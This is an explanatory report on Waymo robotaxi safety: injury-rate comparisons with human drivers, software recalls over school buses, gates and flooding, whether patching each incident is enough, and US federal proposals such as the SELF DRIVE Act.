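Fatal crashes are too rare for the IIHS study to compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers. Human drivers in its data were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles Waymo drove, with a one-in-three chance of none. Waymo had none, but this is almost no evidence that it is safer or less safe than human drivers.

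Some of the biases make Waymo look worse than it is. Human drivers fail to report many crashes, and Waymo corrects for this only in its any-injury figure. The evidence that its cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets is strong, because even a sizeable bias would not erase an 80% reduction and three methods agree. There is no comparable evidence for Zoox, and Waymo's results would not automatically apply to a new city.

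### Low crash rates and repeated violations

The errors behind Waymo's recalls hardly appear in these rates. Its recall filings on the pole, gates and chains describe 17 collisions up to December 2024, but Teoh and colleagues counted only one driverless Waymo crash with a fixed object in almost the same period. They excluded crashes on private property and minor events such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. These exclusions make sense for a comparison with police reports, but they remove much of the evidence that led to the recalls.

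The school-bus violations affect the rates even less. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and illegally passes 100 stopped school buses, with a one-in-1,000 chance of injuring a child each time. That adds an average of 0.1 injury crashes a year. At Waymo's current rate, the fleet would have about 67 injury crashes a year, while human drivers would have about 377 over the same distance. Preventing every violation would leave the fleet's total at about 67, but it would still be worth doing because the danger falls on children who rely on traffic stopping, and the car gains only a few seconds by passing.

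A robotaxi can also injure someone without the crash leading to a recall. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating, as The Straits Times reported in November, but none of Waymo's eight recalls concerns this crash.

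Data from millions of miles are a good basis for deciding whether a robotaxi fleet reduces injuries overall. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, wants the public to judge robotaxis by such data rather than by "a single viral video", as quoted by Smart Cities Dive. But ignoring single videos would be a poor way to find defects, because one video may show an error that every car in the fleet would repeat.

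### Is one patch per incident enough?

Companies present their quick repairs as evidence that the system works. Waymo told Motor1 that it had "identified an area of improvement" on freeways, restricted its cars and notified regulators before deciding to file a recall.

Critics object that Waymo fixes each failure after it happens on a public road, and that similar failures follow. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* contrasted the company's promise of "continuous improvement" with at least five school-bus violations after the supposed fix. The later school-bus violations and the closed-lane events of autumn 2026 are stronger evidence for the objection because they came after Waymo had finished the updates.

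How well patching works depends on how many kinds of error there are and how often each occurs. Suppose two fleets each make one dangerous error every 500,000 miles. In the first, 20 kinds of error each occur once every 10 million miles. In the second, 1,000 kinds each occur once every 500 million miles. Ten patches that each eliminate one kind of error would halve the first fleet's error rate but reduce the second's by only 1%. The second fleet needs changes that each prevent many kinds of error, such as slowing down whenever the software's estimate of what lies ahead is uncertain.

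Waymo's cars passed school buses and entered closed lanes often enough that a good patch could make a real difference. But in the pole, school-bus and flood recalls, and possibly some of the freeway events, the software detected the relevant object or condition and then gave it too little weight. This similarity may be a coincidence, because different code could be responsible each time. If there is a shared cause, four separate repairs would leave it in place. Outsiders can't check because the cause fields in the filings are blank.

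A useful test of a patch is whether similar events become rarer per mile or per encounter once every car has it, but Waymo has not published those rates.

### Federal proposals

In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold in its crash-reporting order, bringing it closer to the thresholds for police reports. Teoh and colleagues welcome the change because it makes comparisons with human drivers easier. But NHTSA may now receive fewer reports of minor contacts, which can be an early sign of a defect, as they were with the gates.

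NHTSA also plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and create tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. The tests could include a stopped school bus. But Waymo's school-bus defect arrived with a routine update, so a test would have caught it only if the company had to repeat the test for each major release.

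The main proposal for robotaxis in Congress is the SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026. It relies on the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* reports that the bill would require federal standards by September 2027. A House subcommittee advanced it 12 to 11, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), and by April it had not passed the House.

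An earlier draft of the bill would have let manufacturers certify their own safety cases and submit them to NHTSA, according to Smart Cities Dive. In Land Line's *Don’t take the driverless trucking company’s word for it, OOIDA says* (2026), the truck drivers' association OOIDA objects that the bill as introduced does not require the government to verify a safety case, and that companies might never have to hand one over. A safety case that nobody outside the company checks would have much the same weakness as a recall report.

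According to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*, the draft also included a national database to replace the current crash-reporting order, with quarterly reports of miles driven in revenue service. These compulsory mileage reports could be used to calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo if the reports included empty trips. Calculating a fallback layer's catch rate would also require companies to report successful interventions. Representative Kevin Mullin criticised the bill at a hearing for adding no meaningful data requirements beyond the collision data NHTSA already collects.

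A separate House bill on surface transportation, released in May 2026, would require safety cases for driverless trucks but not robotaxis. Manufacturers would have to show that a truck can recognise school buses and emergency vehicles and bring itself to a safe stop, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. The Transportation Department would have two years to write the standard.

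The SELF DRIVE draft would also bar states from regulating vehicles whose safety case is on file with NHTSA. Supporters want one set of rules instead of a different one in every state. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called this assertion of federal authority "broad and unnecessary". A state agency closed California's freeways to Waymo in November. Smart Cities Dive reports that the draft might still allow states to regulate vehicles already in use, so it is unclear whether the draft would have prevented that closure.
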